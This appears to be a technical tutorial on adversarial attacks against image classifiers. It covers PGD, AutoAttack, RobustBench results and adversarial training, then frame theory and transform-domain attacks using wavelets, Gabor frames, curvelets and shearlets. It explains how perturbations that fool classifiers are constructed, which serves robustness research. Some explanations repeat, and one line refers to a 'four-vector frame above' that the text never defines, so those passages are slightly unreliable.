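# Adversarial perturbations in overcomplete transform domains and what adversarial training does against them

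## Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input that makes a neural network misclassify it. For example, an attacker can shift a photograph's pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly will now mislabel it. Researchers have studied the problem for more than a decade, mostly in image classification. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, trains the network on images that an attack has already perturbed.

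An attacker who could replace the whole image could always fool the model, so every study has to limit the perturbation. Most limit it pixel by pixel. A smaller number limit the changes to the coefficients of a transform, which represents the image as a combination of many patterns, such as a short wave at one place and orientation, with one coefficient for each. The transform is overcomplete if it has more coefficients than the image has pixels. In *Frame the adversary*, Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues (2026) built an attack that works this way and tested it on models that included adversarially trained ones. The attack succeeded against those models, but what that success means depends on what adversarial training is meant to protect against, which is narrower than its name suggests.

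### Classifiers, losses and perturbation sets

An image $x$ is stored as $n$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of 32 × 32 colour pictures in ten classes, has $n = 3072$. A classifier with parameters $\theta$ computes one score per class from $x$ and predicts the class with the highest score. Training lowers a loss $L(\theta, x, y)$, which grows as the scores favour classes other than the correct label $y$. The loss is usually cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the classifier gives to $y$.

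A perturbation $\delta$ is another list of $n$ numbers, and the attacked image is $x + \delta$. The perturbation set $S$ is the collection of all $\delta$ that the attacker may use. In most work $S$ is a ball: every $\delta$ whose size is at most a budget $\varepsilon$. Size can mean several things, and two norms dominate the literature:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\delta_1^2 + \dots + \delta_n^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

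For an image of only three numbers, the perturbation $\delta = (3, -4, 0)/255$ has an ℓ2 norm (Euclidean length) of 5/255 and an ℓ∞ norm (largest single change) of 4/255. The denominator is 255 because image files store each channel as a whole number from 0 to 255. Changing the third number by 4/255 as well would raise the ℓ2 norm to about 6.4/255 but leave the ℓ∞ norm unchanged.

The customary perturbation budgets for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2, define very different sets in 3,072 dimensions, and neither set contains the other. A perturbation that changes every value by 8/255 has an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Conversely, a perturbation within the ℓ2 budget can change one colour channel of one pixel by half its range, about sixteen times what the ℓ∞ budget allows.

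### Projected gradient descent

The attacker's problem is to find the worst perturbation in the set:

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

An attacker wants the model to give a wrong answer, so Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define an adversarial example by the class the model picks. Attacks use the loss as a stand-in because it has a gradient almost everywhere, whereas the chosen class changes in jumps and so has no useful gradient.

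Projected gradient descent (PGD) climbs that gradient. (The name comes from descent on the negative loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard attack. It starts at zero or at a random point of $S$ and repeats one update:

$$\delta^{k+1} = \Pi_S\big(\delta^k + \gamma\, s(g^k)\big), \qquad g^k = \nabla_\delta L(\theta, x + \delta^k, y).$$

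Here $\gamma$ is the step size, $s$ turns the gradient into a direction, and the projection $\Pi_S$ replaces a point outside $S$ with the nearest point in $S$. For an ℓ∞ ball, the projection clips each coordinate to the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$. For an ℓ2 ball, it shrinks any vector longer than $\varepsilon$ to length $\varepsilon$. The attack also clips the resulting image to values between 0 and 1.

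The direction $s$ depends on the norm. A small step $v$ changes the loss by about $g \cdot v$, so the best step maximizes $g \cdot v$ among steps of length $\gamma$ in the budget's norm. Under ℓ∞, each coordinate can move by up to $\gamma$ independently. Each coordinate with a nonzero gradient, however small, should therefore move the full $\gamma$ in the direction that raises the loss, which gives the step $\gamma\,\mathrm{sign}(g)$. Under ℓ2, moving one coordinate leaves less length for the others, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the best step is parallel to the gradient, $\gamma\, g/\|g\|_2$. For $g = (3, -4, 0)$, the ℓ∞ step is $\gamma(1, -1, 0)$ and raises the loss by about $7\gamma$, while the ℓ2 step is $\gamma(0.6, -0.8, 0)$ and raises it by about $5\gamma$. These gains are $\gamma$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values and $\gamma$ times its Euclidean length,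 which are the dual norms of ℓ∞ and ℓ2 respectively. The same calculation gives the best step for other perturbation sets.

PGD is not guaranteed to reach the true maximum, because the loss of a neural network has many separate peaks. Mądry and colleagues examined this by restarting PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The attack ended at peaks that were far apart but had nearly equal losses, with no outliers. They conjectured from this that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. The conjecture is reasonable for ordinary networks, but it turned out not to hold for some defended ones.

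### What adversarial training aims to secure

Adversarial training puts the attacker's problem inside the training problem. In the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, the trainer solves

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y)\Big],$$

where the expectation is an average over the images and labels that the model will meet. In practice each training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD on each to approximate the inner maximum, and then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss on the perturbed images. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies using the gradient at the inner maximum as a gradient for the whole problem. Its assumptions do not quite hold for neural networks, and Mądry and colleagues relied on the fact that the loss kept falling anyway.

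Adversarial training aims for a correct answer on $x + \delta$ for every $\delta$ in $S$. If the inner maximum is small enough at some image, no perturbation in $S$ can fool the model on that image. The objective does not include perturbations outside $S$.

Adversarial training gives only partial robustness, even to perturbations in $S$. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 with seven PGD steps and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. It classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly, and 45.8% after a 20-step PGD attack with the same budget. On MNIST, a much easier collection of handwritten digits, accuracy under the strongest attack they tried was 89.3% with a budget of 0.3. Robustness also depended on the training attack and the size of the network. When they replaced PGD with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$ along the gradient's sign,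 networks trained at large budgets became robust to FGSM perturbations but had no resistance to PGD in the same set. Small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to one class.

Some protection carries over to perturbations outside $S$. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) lists a WideResNet-70-16, a large convolutional network, that was trained for ℓ∞ perturbations of 8/255 and still classified 69.78% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly when attacked with ℓ2 perturbations of 0.5. A network of the same architecture trained for that ℓ2 budget scores 84.97%, about 15 points higher, according to *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025). How much protection carries over to sets that are not ℓp balls has to be measured.

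### White-box attacks, transfer attacks and AutoAttack

PGD needs the gradient of the model under attack, which in practice means access to the model's architecture and parameters. An attack that uses this access is called a white-box attack. Black-box attacks don't need it. In one kind, the transfer attack, the attacker computes the perturbation on a source model and applies it to a different target model. Another kind queries the target many times and uses only its outputs.

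Perturbations transferred from another model are normally weaker than a white-box attack on the target model itself. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues kept 50.0% accuracy under seven-step white-box PGD. It kept 64.2% when the same attack was computed on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when the attack was computed on a copy trained only on clean images. If a transferred perturbation succeeds where the white-box attack failed, the likely explanation is gradient masking, in which the defence makes the gradient uninformative without removing the adversarial perturbations. For example, a model with an added differential-equation layer on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended image classifiers, scored 71.28% under the standard white-box and query attacks, but 64.20% when perturbations transferred from another robust network were added.

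Gradient masking can result simply from the scale of a model's scores. Croce and Hein ran PGD on a defended CIFAR-10 model whose scores were so large that the cross-entropy gradient rounded to zero in nearly every coordinate. PGD could not make progress, so the model looked robust. Dividing all the scores by a constant restored the gradient without changing the model's answers, and much of the apparent robustness disappeared. They also found that PGD with a fixed step size tends to stall, however many steps remain.

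Their remedy was AutoAttack, an ensemble of four attacks with no settings for the user to tune:

- APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. It begins with steps of $2\varepsilon$, halves them when too few recent steps have raised the loss, and resumes from the best point so far.
- APGD-DLR uses the same scheme on a different loss, the difference of logits ratio. That loss compares the correct class's score with a rival's and divides by a gap between other top scores, so that rescaling cancels out. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
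- FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer, again with nine target classes.
- Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes, up to 5,000 queries per image, and keeps those that help.

An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein applied the ensemble to more than 50 published models and, in all but two cases, found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported. For 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points. They proposed the ensemble as a minimum test, and it is still used as one. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (November 2026), which studies adversarial training that needs little compute, uses AutoAttack at 8/255 as its main measure. On the models in that paper, every image that withstood the two APGD attacks also withstood FAB and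 Square Attack, as expected when there is no gradient masking. However, all four attacks search only the ℓp ball that the user specifies.

### RobustBench and the scores in late 2026

RobustBench ranks models by robust accuracy under AutoAttack and also accepts stronger, hand-adapted attacks. Its perturbation budgets, which most papers follow, are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2 for CIFAR-10, 8/255 in ℓ∞ for CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in ℓ∞ for ImageNet, usually at 224 × 224 pixels. It excludes defences that depend on randomness or an optimisation loop at inference, and Huang and colleagues point out that the remaining competitive models all rely on adversarial training.

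On the RobustBench leaderboard for CIFAR-10, an ordinarily trained network classifies 94.78% of clean images correctly and 0% under attack. The 2017 model of Mądry and colleagues classifies 44.04% correctly under attack. As of April 2026, the leaderboard's best confirmed figure at a perturbation size of 8/255 was 73.71%, for a network trained with 300 million synthetic images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, so the leaderboard no longer has all the best results. The table gives the highest AutoAttack scores from published work, excluding any that a stronger attack has since lowered below another model's score.

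| Images and budget | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 74.97% | 95.76% | ViT-L/2, a vision transformer (Wu and colleagues) |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 87.28% | 95.51% | MeanSparse WideResNet-70-16 (listed by Bunzel) |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 44.07% | 82.45% | ViT-L/2 (Wu and colleagues) |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | MeanSparse Swin-L (listed by Bunzel) |

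The scores in the two MeanSparse rows may be a little high. MeanSparse is a processing step, added to a network after adversarial training, that suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. According to RobustBench, attacks adapted to this step lowered the score of one MeanSparse model from 75.28% to 73.10% on the CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ leaderboard, and that of another from 44.78% to 42.25% on CIFAR-100.

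Even the best CIFAR-10 model fails on a quarter of the test images under perturbations from the set it was trained on. Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images, by an average of 7.6 percentage points across the 96 CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ models that Bunzel could match with an ordinarily trained network of the same or a similar architecture.

### Attack success rate and visual similarity

Papers on attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of attacked inputs that the model misclassifies. Measured over the whole test set, this is 100% minus the robust accuracy. Some authors count only images that the model classified correctly before the attack, which gives a lower rate. For the Mądry model on RobustBench, with 87.14% clean and 44.04% robust accuracy, the success rate is about 56% under the first convention and about 49% under the second. A success rate means little without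 the perturbation set and the budget, since any attack succeeds if $\varepsilon$ is large enough.

When two attacks use differently shaped sets, their budgets are not directly comparable, and authors often add a measure of how much the picture has visibly changed. Kouni and colleagues use the structural similarity index (SSIM), which Wang, Bovik, Sheikh and Simoncelli introduced in 2004. It compares two images $a$ and $b$ window by window and averages the results:

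$$\mathrm{SSIM}(a,b) = \frac{(2\mu_a\mu_b + c_1)(2\sigma_{ab} + c_2)}{(\mu_a^2 + \mu_b^2 + c_1)(\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + c_2)}.$$

In each window, $\mu$ is the mean brightness, $\sigma^2$ the variance and $\sigma_{ab}$ the covariance. The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ prevent division by zero. Identical images score 1, and lower values mean less similarity.

SSIM depends heavily on where the perturbation falls. Suppose an attacker adds random noise of plus or minus 8/255 to every pixel of a window, leaving its mean brightness unchanged. With the usual $c_2 = 0.0009$, SSIM drops to about 0.48 in a perfectly flat window, such as clear sky, but stays near 0.99 in a strongly textured window with a standard deviation of 0.2, even though the noise has the same ℓ∞ norm in both. An attack that concentrates its changes in edges and texture can therefore keep a high SSIM at a size that would be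 plainly visible on a smooth background.

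## Overcomplete transforms: frames, wavelets, Gabor systems and curvelets

To shape a perturbation around edges and textures, an attacker needs coordinates that each measure a whole pattern, because one pixel's value is not enough to tell whether the pixel lies on an edge, in a striped fabric or in clear sky. An orthogonal transform has exactly as many patterns as the image has pixels. Most transforms in this section have more, and frame theory is the mathematics that describes them. Casazza, Kutyniok and Philipp, in *Introduction to Finite Frame Theory*, trace the theory to Duffin and Schaeffer, who defined frames in 1952 while studying non-harmonic Fourier series. The signal decomposition that Dennis Gabor proposed in 1946 turned out to be a special case.

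### The frame inequality

Take $N$ vectors $\psi_1, \dots, \psi_N$ in a space of dimension $n$, with real or complex entries. They form a frame if there are constants $0 < A \le B < \infty$ such that every nonzero signal $x$ satisfies

$$A \;\le\; \frac{|\langle x, \psi_1\rangle|^2 + \dots + |\langle x, \psi_N\rangle|^2}{\|x\|_2^2} \;\le\; B.$$

The inner product $\langle x, \psi_i\rangle$ measures how strongly the pattern $\psi_i$ is present in $x$, and these $N$ numbers are the frame coefficients of $x$. Because of the lower bound, two different signals never have the same coefficients. In finite dimensions any set of vectors that spans the space is a frame, so the useful information is the values of $A$ and $B$, which bound the ratio between the size of the coefficients and the size of the signal. A frame is tight if $A$ and $B$ can be chosen equal, and the Euclidean length of its coefficient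 vector is then always $\sqrt{A}$ times that of the signal. The redundancy of a frame is $N/n$.

The smallest interesting example has three unit vectors in the plane, 120 degrees apart:

$$\psi_1 = (0, 1), \qquad \psi_2 = \left(\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right), \qquad \psi_3 = \left(-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}, -\tfrac12\right).$$

The Mercedes-Benz frame, named after the car badge, consists of three unit vectors in the plane, spaced 120° apart. A signal $x = (x_1, x_2)$ has the coefficients $x_2$, $\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$ and $-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}x_1 - \tfrac12 x_2$. Their squares add up to $\tfrac32(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$ because the cross terms cancel. The frame is therefore tight with $A = B = 3/2$, which is also its redundancy. For example, $x = (\sqrt3, 1)$ has squared length 4 and coefficients $(1, 1, -2)$, whose squares add up to 6.

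Adding a second copy of $\psi_1$ would make the frame no longer tight, because the vertical component would be measured an extra time. The bounds would become $A = 3/2$, attained by horizontal signals, and $B = 5/2$, attained by vertical ones.

### Four matrices

The analysis operator $\Psi$ is the $N \times n$ matrix whose $i$-th row is $\psi_i^*$, so $\Psi x$ lists the coefficients of $x$. The star denotes the conjugate transpose, which is the ordinary transpose for real matrices.

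The frame operator $\Psi^*\Psi$ is $n \times n$ and acts on signals. Since $\langle \Psi^*\Psi x, x\rangle = \|\Psi x\|_2^2$, its smallest and largest eigenvalues are the best possible values of $A$ and $B$. For a tight frame, the operator is $A$ times the identity. Its trace equals the sum of the squared lengths of the frame vectors, so a tight frame of unit vectors has $nA = N$, which is why $A$ equaled the redundancy $N/n$ in the example.

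The Gram matrix $\Psi\Psi^*$ is $N \times N$ and acts on coefficients. Its entries are the inner products between frame vectors. For the three vectors it is

$$\Psi\Psi^* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The Gram matrix has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the frame operator (here 3/2, twice), and its other $N - n$ eigenvalues are zero. *Frames and numerical approximation* (2016) points out that, even for a tight frame, the Gram matrix is a multiple of the identity only if the frame is an orthonormal basis. Its off-diagonal entries measure how much the patterns overlap, and Kouni and colleagues derive the weights in their attack from the average coherence, which summarizes these entries.

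The pseudo-inverse recovers the signal from its coefficients. Casazza and Lynch (2015), in *A brief introduction to Hilbert space frame theory and its applications*, define it as

$$\Psi^+ = (\Psi^*\Psi)^{-1}\Psi^*, \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \Psi^+\Psi x = x.$$

For a tight frame this is just $\Psi^*/A$, so in the example $\Psi^+ = \tfrac23\Psi^*$.

$\Psi^+\Psi$ is the identity on signals, but $\Psi\Psi^+$ is not the identity on coefficients when $N > n$. The three coefficients of any signal in the plane add up to zero because the three frame vectors do. The valid triples therefore form a plane in three-dimensional space, and a triple such as $(1, 0, 0)$ belongs to no signal. Applying $\Psi^+$ to it still produces a signal, $(0, \tfrac23)$, but that signal's coefficients are $(\tfrac23, -\tfrac13, -\tfrac13)$. $\Psi\Psi^+$ has replaced the invalid triple with the nearest valid one.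 So trying to raise one coefficient by 1 and leave the others alone raises it by only $\tfrac23$ and lowers each of the others by $\tfrac13$.

$\Psi^+$ maps the direction $(1, 1, 1)$ to zero. The signal $x = (\sqrt3, 1)$ has coefficients $(1, 1, -2)$; adding $(1, 1, 1)$ gives $(2, 2, -1)$, and subtracting it gives $(0, 0, -3)$. $\Psi^+$ maps all three vectors to $x$. The same holds for any multiple of $(1, 1, 1)$, so infinitely many coefficient vectors give the same signal. The valid one, $\Psi x$, always has the smallest Euclidean length. Its squared entries sum to 6 here, while those of the other two vectors sum to 9.

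This freedom is useful in signal processing. The triple $(0, 0, -3)$ represents the signal using a single frame vector. Casazza and colleagues note that one can't search for a sparser description like this in a basis, because the coefficients are unique. Redundancy also protects against loss. The three transmitted coefficients add up to zero, so if one goes missing, the receiver can recover it from the other two.

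### Wavelets, with and without redundancy

A wavelet is a short oscillating pattern, and a wavelet transform compares the signal with copies of this pattern at many scales and positions. The simplest version, the Haar transform, replaces each pair of neighbouring samples $(a, b)$ with $(a+b)/\sqrt2$ and $(a-b)/\sqrt2$. The sums form a blurred copy of the signal at half the length, and the differences are the finest wavelet coefficients. Repeating this step on each blurred copy gives the coefficients at the next coarser scale. The total stays at $n$ numbers, so this ordinary discrete wavelet transform has redundancy 1 and is not overcomplete. Other wavelets use weighted averages of more than two samples. Some of these transforms are orthogonal, like Haar's, and others are only nearly so, including the one that the JPEG 2000 image format uses for lossy compression.

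For images, the wavelet transform runs along the rows and then the columns. It produces horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail at each scale. Smooth regions give coefficients close to zero, and an isolated bright point affects only a few coefficients at each scale. *Microlocal Analysis of the Geometric Separation Problem* (2010) describes wavelets as roughly the sparsest representation available for singularities at isolated points.

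One drawback is that the coefficients depend on where the pairs start. The fine-scale Haar coefficients of the signal (0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0) are all zero, since both members of every pair are equal. If the signal is moved one place to the right, two of them become nonzero, $-1/\sqrt2$ and $1/\sqrt2$. The undecimated wavelet transform removes this dependence by using every neighbouring pair, including the overlapping ones. If the signal wraps around at its ends, one level of the transform consists of two Haar bases offset by one sample. Casazza and colleagues note that a union of $L$ orthonormal bases is a tight frame with $A = L$, so one level has $A = 2$ and redundancy 2. With $J$ levels, the redundancy is $J + 1$ for sound and $3J + 1$ for images, which makes 13 for an image at four levels.

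Undecimated wavelets still confuse the two diagonals. Durand, in *On the construction of discrete directional wavelets*, traces this to the way the two-dimensional wavelets arise as products of one-dimensional ones. A wavelet is roughly a short piece of a cosine, and

$$\cos a \cos b = \tfrac12\cos(a+b) + \tfrac12\cos(a-b).$$

A standard two-dimensional wavelet behaves roughly like the product $\cos a\cos b = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a+b) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(a-b)$, where $a$ grows along the rows and $b$ along the columns. The two terms on the right are waves along opposite diagonals, and the product responds equally to both. The dual-tree complex wavelet transform, which Nick Kingsbury developed in the late 1990s, separates them by adding a second wavelet transform whose wavelets are about a quarter of a cycle out of step and so behave like sines. Since $\cos a\cos b - \sin a\sin b = \cos(a+b)$, subtracting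 the sine product from the cosine product isolates one diagonal. The transform distinguishes six directions, and its coefficient magnitudes barely change when the image shifts. Its redundancy is 2 for sound and 4 for images, regardless of the number of levels.

The continuous wavelet transform has a coefficient for every scale $a > 0$ and every position $b$, given by the inner product of the signal with $a^{-1/2}\psi((t-b)/a)$. A computer has to discretize both scale and position. Ten scales per octave over eight octaves give 80 coefficients for each sample of a recording. Analysts accept this redundancy because the result is easy to read. A click appears as a narrow column across the scales, and a tone that rises in pitch appears as a continuous ridge. Two-dimensional versions add a rotation angle.

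### Gabor frames and the short-time Fourier transform

A wavelet gets shorter as its frequency rises. A Gabor frame instead uses one window $g$, typically a smooth bump such as a Gaussian, at every frequency. For a signal of $n$ samples, indexed by $j$, its vectors are

$$\psi_{k,p}(j) = e^{2\pi i \beta p j/n}\, g(j - \alpha k), \qquad k = 0, \dots, \tfrac{n}{\alpha}-1, \quad p = 0, \dots, \tfrac{n}{\beta}-1.$$

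Here $\alpha$ is the distance in samples between neighbouring window positions, and $\beta$ is the distance between neighbouring frequencies, in cycles per signal length. The system has $n^2/(\alpha\beta)$ vectors, so its redundancy is $n/(\alpha\beta)$. A clip of 1,024 samples with $\alpha = 64$ and $\beta = 4$ has 16 positions and 256 frequencies, which gives 4,096 coefficients and a redundancy of 4.

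These coefficients are samples of the short-time Fourier transform, which cuts out a piece of the signal with the window, takes its Fourier transform, moves the window along and repeats. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ there would be $n^2$ coefficients. A spectrogram, a picture of a sound with time on one axis and pitch on the other, shows the coefficients' squared magnitudes. Gabor frames compactly represent patterns that stay regular over about the width of the window, such as held notes in sound and stripes, weaves and other repeating textures in images. A click much shorter than the window spreads over all frequencies.

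On an image, a Gabor frame is usually applied along the rows and along the columns, like the ordinary wavelet transform. The result differs because Gabor waves are complex, so the product $e^{ia}e^{ib} = e^{i(a+b)}$ is a single wave whose direction depends on the ratio of the two frequencies. Applying the frame along both axes also squares the redundancy. One 32 × 32 colour channel with $\alpha = \beta = 4$ has $N = 64$ along each side, hence 4,096 coefficients for 1,024 pixels. Kouni and colleagues warn that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are difficult to choose and strongly affect how well a Gabor frame represents data.

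### Curvelets and shearlets

In an image with sides of length 1, a wavelet at scale $2^{-j}$ covers a roughly square patch of side $2^{-j}$, so covering an edge that crosses the image takes about $2^j$ wavelets. Long, thin patterns could cover the same edge in smaller numbers, as long as the edge does not curve out of them. Over a short length $\ell$, a smooth curve departs from its tangent by an amount proportional to $\ell^2$, so a pattern of length $\ell$ needs a width of about $\ell^2$ to contain its piece of the edge.

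Curvelets are needle-shaped. *Fast Discrete Curvelet Transforms* (Candès, Demanet and colleagues, 2005) defines each one by a scale $j$, an angle and a position. A curvelet is about $2^{-j/2}$ long and $2^{-j}$ wide, so at $j = 8$ its length is about 1/16 of the image and its width about 1/256. It oscillates across its width and is smooth along its length. Neighbouring angles differ by $2\pi \cdot 2^{-\lfloor j/2 \rfloor}$, so the number of directions doubles at every second scale. Together with direction-free patterns for the coarsest scale, the curvelets form a tight frame with $A = 1$. Durand gives the redundancy of the digital version as 7.2.

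The main theorem about curvelets concerns idealised images that are smooth except for a jump along a curve with bounded curvature (a $C^2$ curve). Let $f$ be such an image and $f_m$ the approximation that keeps only the $m$ largest curvelet coefficients. Then

$$\|f - f_m\|_2^2 \;\le\; C\,(\log m)^3\, m^{-2}.$$

For wavelets the corresponding error falls only as $m^{-1}$. A rough count explains both rates. About $2^j$ wavelets at scale $2^{-j}$ touch the edge, each with a coefficient of about $2^{-j}$. Keeping all of these wavelets down to scale $2^{-J}$ takes $m \approx 2^J$ terms, and the squares of the omitted coefficients add up to about $2^{-J}$, or $1/m$. Only about $2^{j/2}$ curvelets at scale $2^{-j}$ lie along the edge, with coefficients of about $2^{-3j/4}$. The squares of the omitted coefficients again add up to about $2^{-J}$, but $m \approx 2^{J/2}$, so the error is about $1/m^2$.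 Curvelets that cross the edge at an angle contribute little, because they do not oscillate perpendicular to it.

According to Candès, Demanet and colleagues, no other representation achieves a better rate on these images, up to a logarithmic factor. This surprised people in the field because, as Candès and Donoho write in *Curvelets*, there was a widespread belief that an efficient representation must adapt to each image and track its edges. They showed that a fixed frame does nearly as well.

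The theorem is asymptotic, and its logarithmic factor matters at practical values of $m$. At $m = 100$ the factor $(\log m)^3$ is about 98, so with equal constants the bound is no better than the wavelet rate. At $m = 10{,}000$ it is about 13 times better. Photographs also contain more than smooth regions with clean edges. Durand observes that ordinary wavelets sometimes compress images better than curvelets at practical bit rates, because a redundant frame has more coefficients to store. Durand's own directional transform is not redundant, and its advantage over the JPEG 2000 wavelets depended on the picture. Rebuilding a 512 × 512 test photograph full of striped cloth from the 10,000 largest coefficients gave about 30% less squared error than with those wavelets. On a picture of a fresco with little texture, the gain was about 4%.

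Shearlets reach the same goal by slanting a pattern instead of rotating it. Qin and Guo (2014), in *Two-stage Geometric Information Guided Image Reconstruction*, define them by a scale $a$, a shear $s$ and a position $t$:

$$\psi_{a,s,t}(x) = |\det M|^{-1/2}\,\psi\big(M^{-1}(x - t)\big), \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -s \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} a & 0 \\ 0 & \sqrt a \end{pmatrix}.$$

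The right-hand matrix scales one axis by $a$ and the other by $\sqrt a$, which for small $a$ gives the same needle shape as a curvelet. The left-hand matrix shears it. Shearing suits digital images because a shear by a whole number maps the pixel grid onto itself, whereas most rotations do not. *Sparsity Equivalence of Anisotropic Decompositions* (2011) shows that shearlets have the same approximation rate as curvelets, including the logarithmic factor. In Qin and Guo's implementation, every combination of scale and shear produces an output as large as the image, so the redundancy equals the number of combinations, which can be in the dozens.

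| Transform | Parameters of a coefficient | Compact for | Redundancy on images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discrete wavelets | Scale, position, three orientations | Smooth regions, isolated points | 1 |
| Undecimated wavelets | The same, at every pixel | The same, wherever they fall | $3J + 1$ for $J$ levels |
| Dual-tree wavelets | Scale, position, six directions | Points, short oriented details | 4 |
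| Continuous wavelets | Scale, position, sometimes angle | Clicks and sliding tones (in sound) | One per sampled scale and angle |
| Gabor frame | Position, frequency along each axis | Regular textures | $(n/\alpha\beta)^2$ |
| Curvelets | Scale, angle, position | Smooth edges | About 7.2 |
| Shearlets | Scale, shear, position | Smooth edges | One per scale and shear (Qin and Guo) |

Real images contain both point and curve singularities, and *Microlocal Analysis of the Geometric Separation Problem* concludes that no single basis represents the mixture well. It combines wavelets and curvelets in a single, more redundant system to find sparse coefficients.

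### Why redundancy helps with position, frequency and direction

The uncertainty principle applies to every pattern, whether in a basis or a frame. The more precisely a pattern is confined in space, the wider the range of frequencies it contains. The patterns in a basis must also represent every signal without redundancy, which patterns well confined in both space and frequency often cannot do.

By the Balian–Low theorem, if a Gabor system on the real line is an orthonormal basis, its window must be badly spread out in time or in frequency. This restriction disappears at any redundancy above 1. A Gaussian window, which has the smallest possible joint spread in time and frequency, then gives a frame.

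Durand proved a similar result for direction. A directional transform divides the frequency plane into wedges, one for each scale and direction. In an ideal basis, each wavelet's spectrum fills one wedge exactly, but such sharp cut-offs make the wavelet spread widely in space. Smoothing the cut-offs makes neighbouring spectra overlap, and the wavelets then form a basis only if the overlaps cancel. If the number of directions grows at finer scales, as it does for curvelets, some wedge has at least five neighbours. Durand showed that the overlaps then cannot all cancel while the spectra stay close to their wedges. In Durand's non-redundant transform, each of the 12 finest wavelets also responded to a second, mirror-image direction.

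A frame doesn't need the exact fit that a basis does, so it can leave gaps that give the smoothed edges room. Durand constructed tight directional frames with redundancy arbitrarily close to 1, so very little redundancy is enough in theory. However, the wavelets spread out in space as the redundancy approaches 1, and Durand estimated that a practical value would be somewhat below 2.

The extra coefficients take time and memory, though often less than one would expect from their number. One version of the digital curvelet transform takes about as much computation as 6 to 10 fast Fourier transforms of the image. Inverting a frame that is not tight can take longer. Each step of the standard iterative method multiplies the error by $(B-A)/(B+A)$, which is 1/4 for the four-vector frame above but close to 1 when the bounds are far apart.

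A more serious problem for an attacker is that most coefficient vectors don't correspond to any image. The 4,096 Gabor coefficients of a 32 × 32 channel must lie in a subspace of dimension 1,024. If the coefficients for a tight frame of this size are chosen at random, mapping them to the nearest valid vector with $\Psi\Psi^+$ preserves, on average, only a quarter of their squared length. For curvelets the figure is about 14%. A bound on the coefficients is therefore ambiguous unless the attacker specifies whether they must come from an actual perturbation of the image.

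## Attacks that use orthogonal transforms

In an orthogonal transform, every list of coefficients belongs to exactly one image, so this ambiguity does not arise. An attacker can change one coefficient without changing the others. Most attacks that use orthogonal transforms use the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which writes an image as a sum of cosine waves and is the basis of JPEG compression. Others use the discrete Fourier transform, which uses complex exponentials instead of cosines, or a non-redundant wavelet transform.

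An attack can use the transform in three ways. Coefficient-limited attacks bound the change to each coefficient instead of each pixel. Band-limited attacks change only some frequencies. Masked-input attacks filter the image while computing the gradient, but still bound the change to each pixel. Only a coefficient limit replaces the usual perturbation set with one of a different shape. Attacks that keep the pixel limit search all or part of the usual set in a different way.

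### What a change of basis alters

Let $O$ be the matrix of an orthogonal transform, so that $O^TO$ is the identity, and let $u = O\delta$ be the coefficients of a perturbation. Then

$$\|u\|_2^2 = \delta^T O^T O\,\delta = \|\delta\|_2^2.$$

An ℓ2 ball therefore contains the same perturbations in every orthonormal basis, and PGD takes the same steps within it. The gradient with respect to the coefficients is $Og$, so the ℓ2 step is $\gamma\,Og/\|Og\|_2$. Transforming this back gives $\gamma\,g/\|g\|_2$, the ordinary pixel step, so an ℓ2 attack on DCT coefficients is the same as an ℓ2 attack on pixels.

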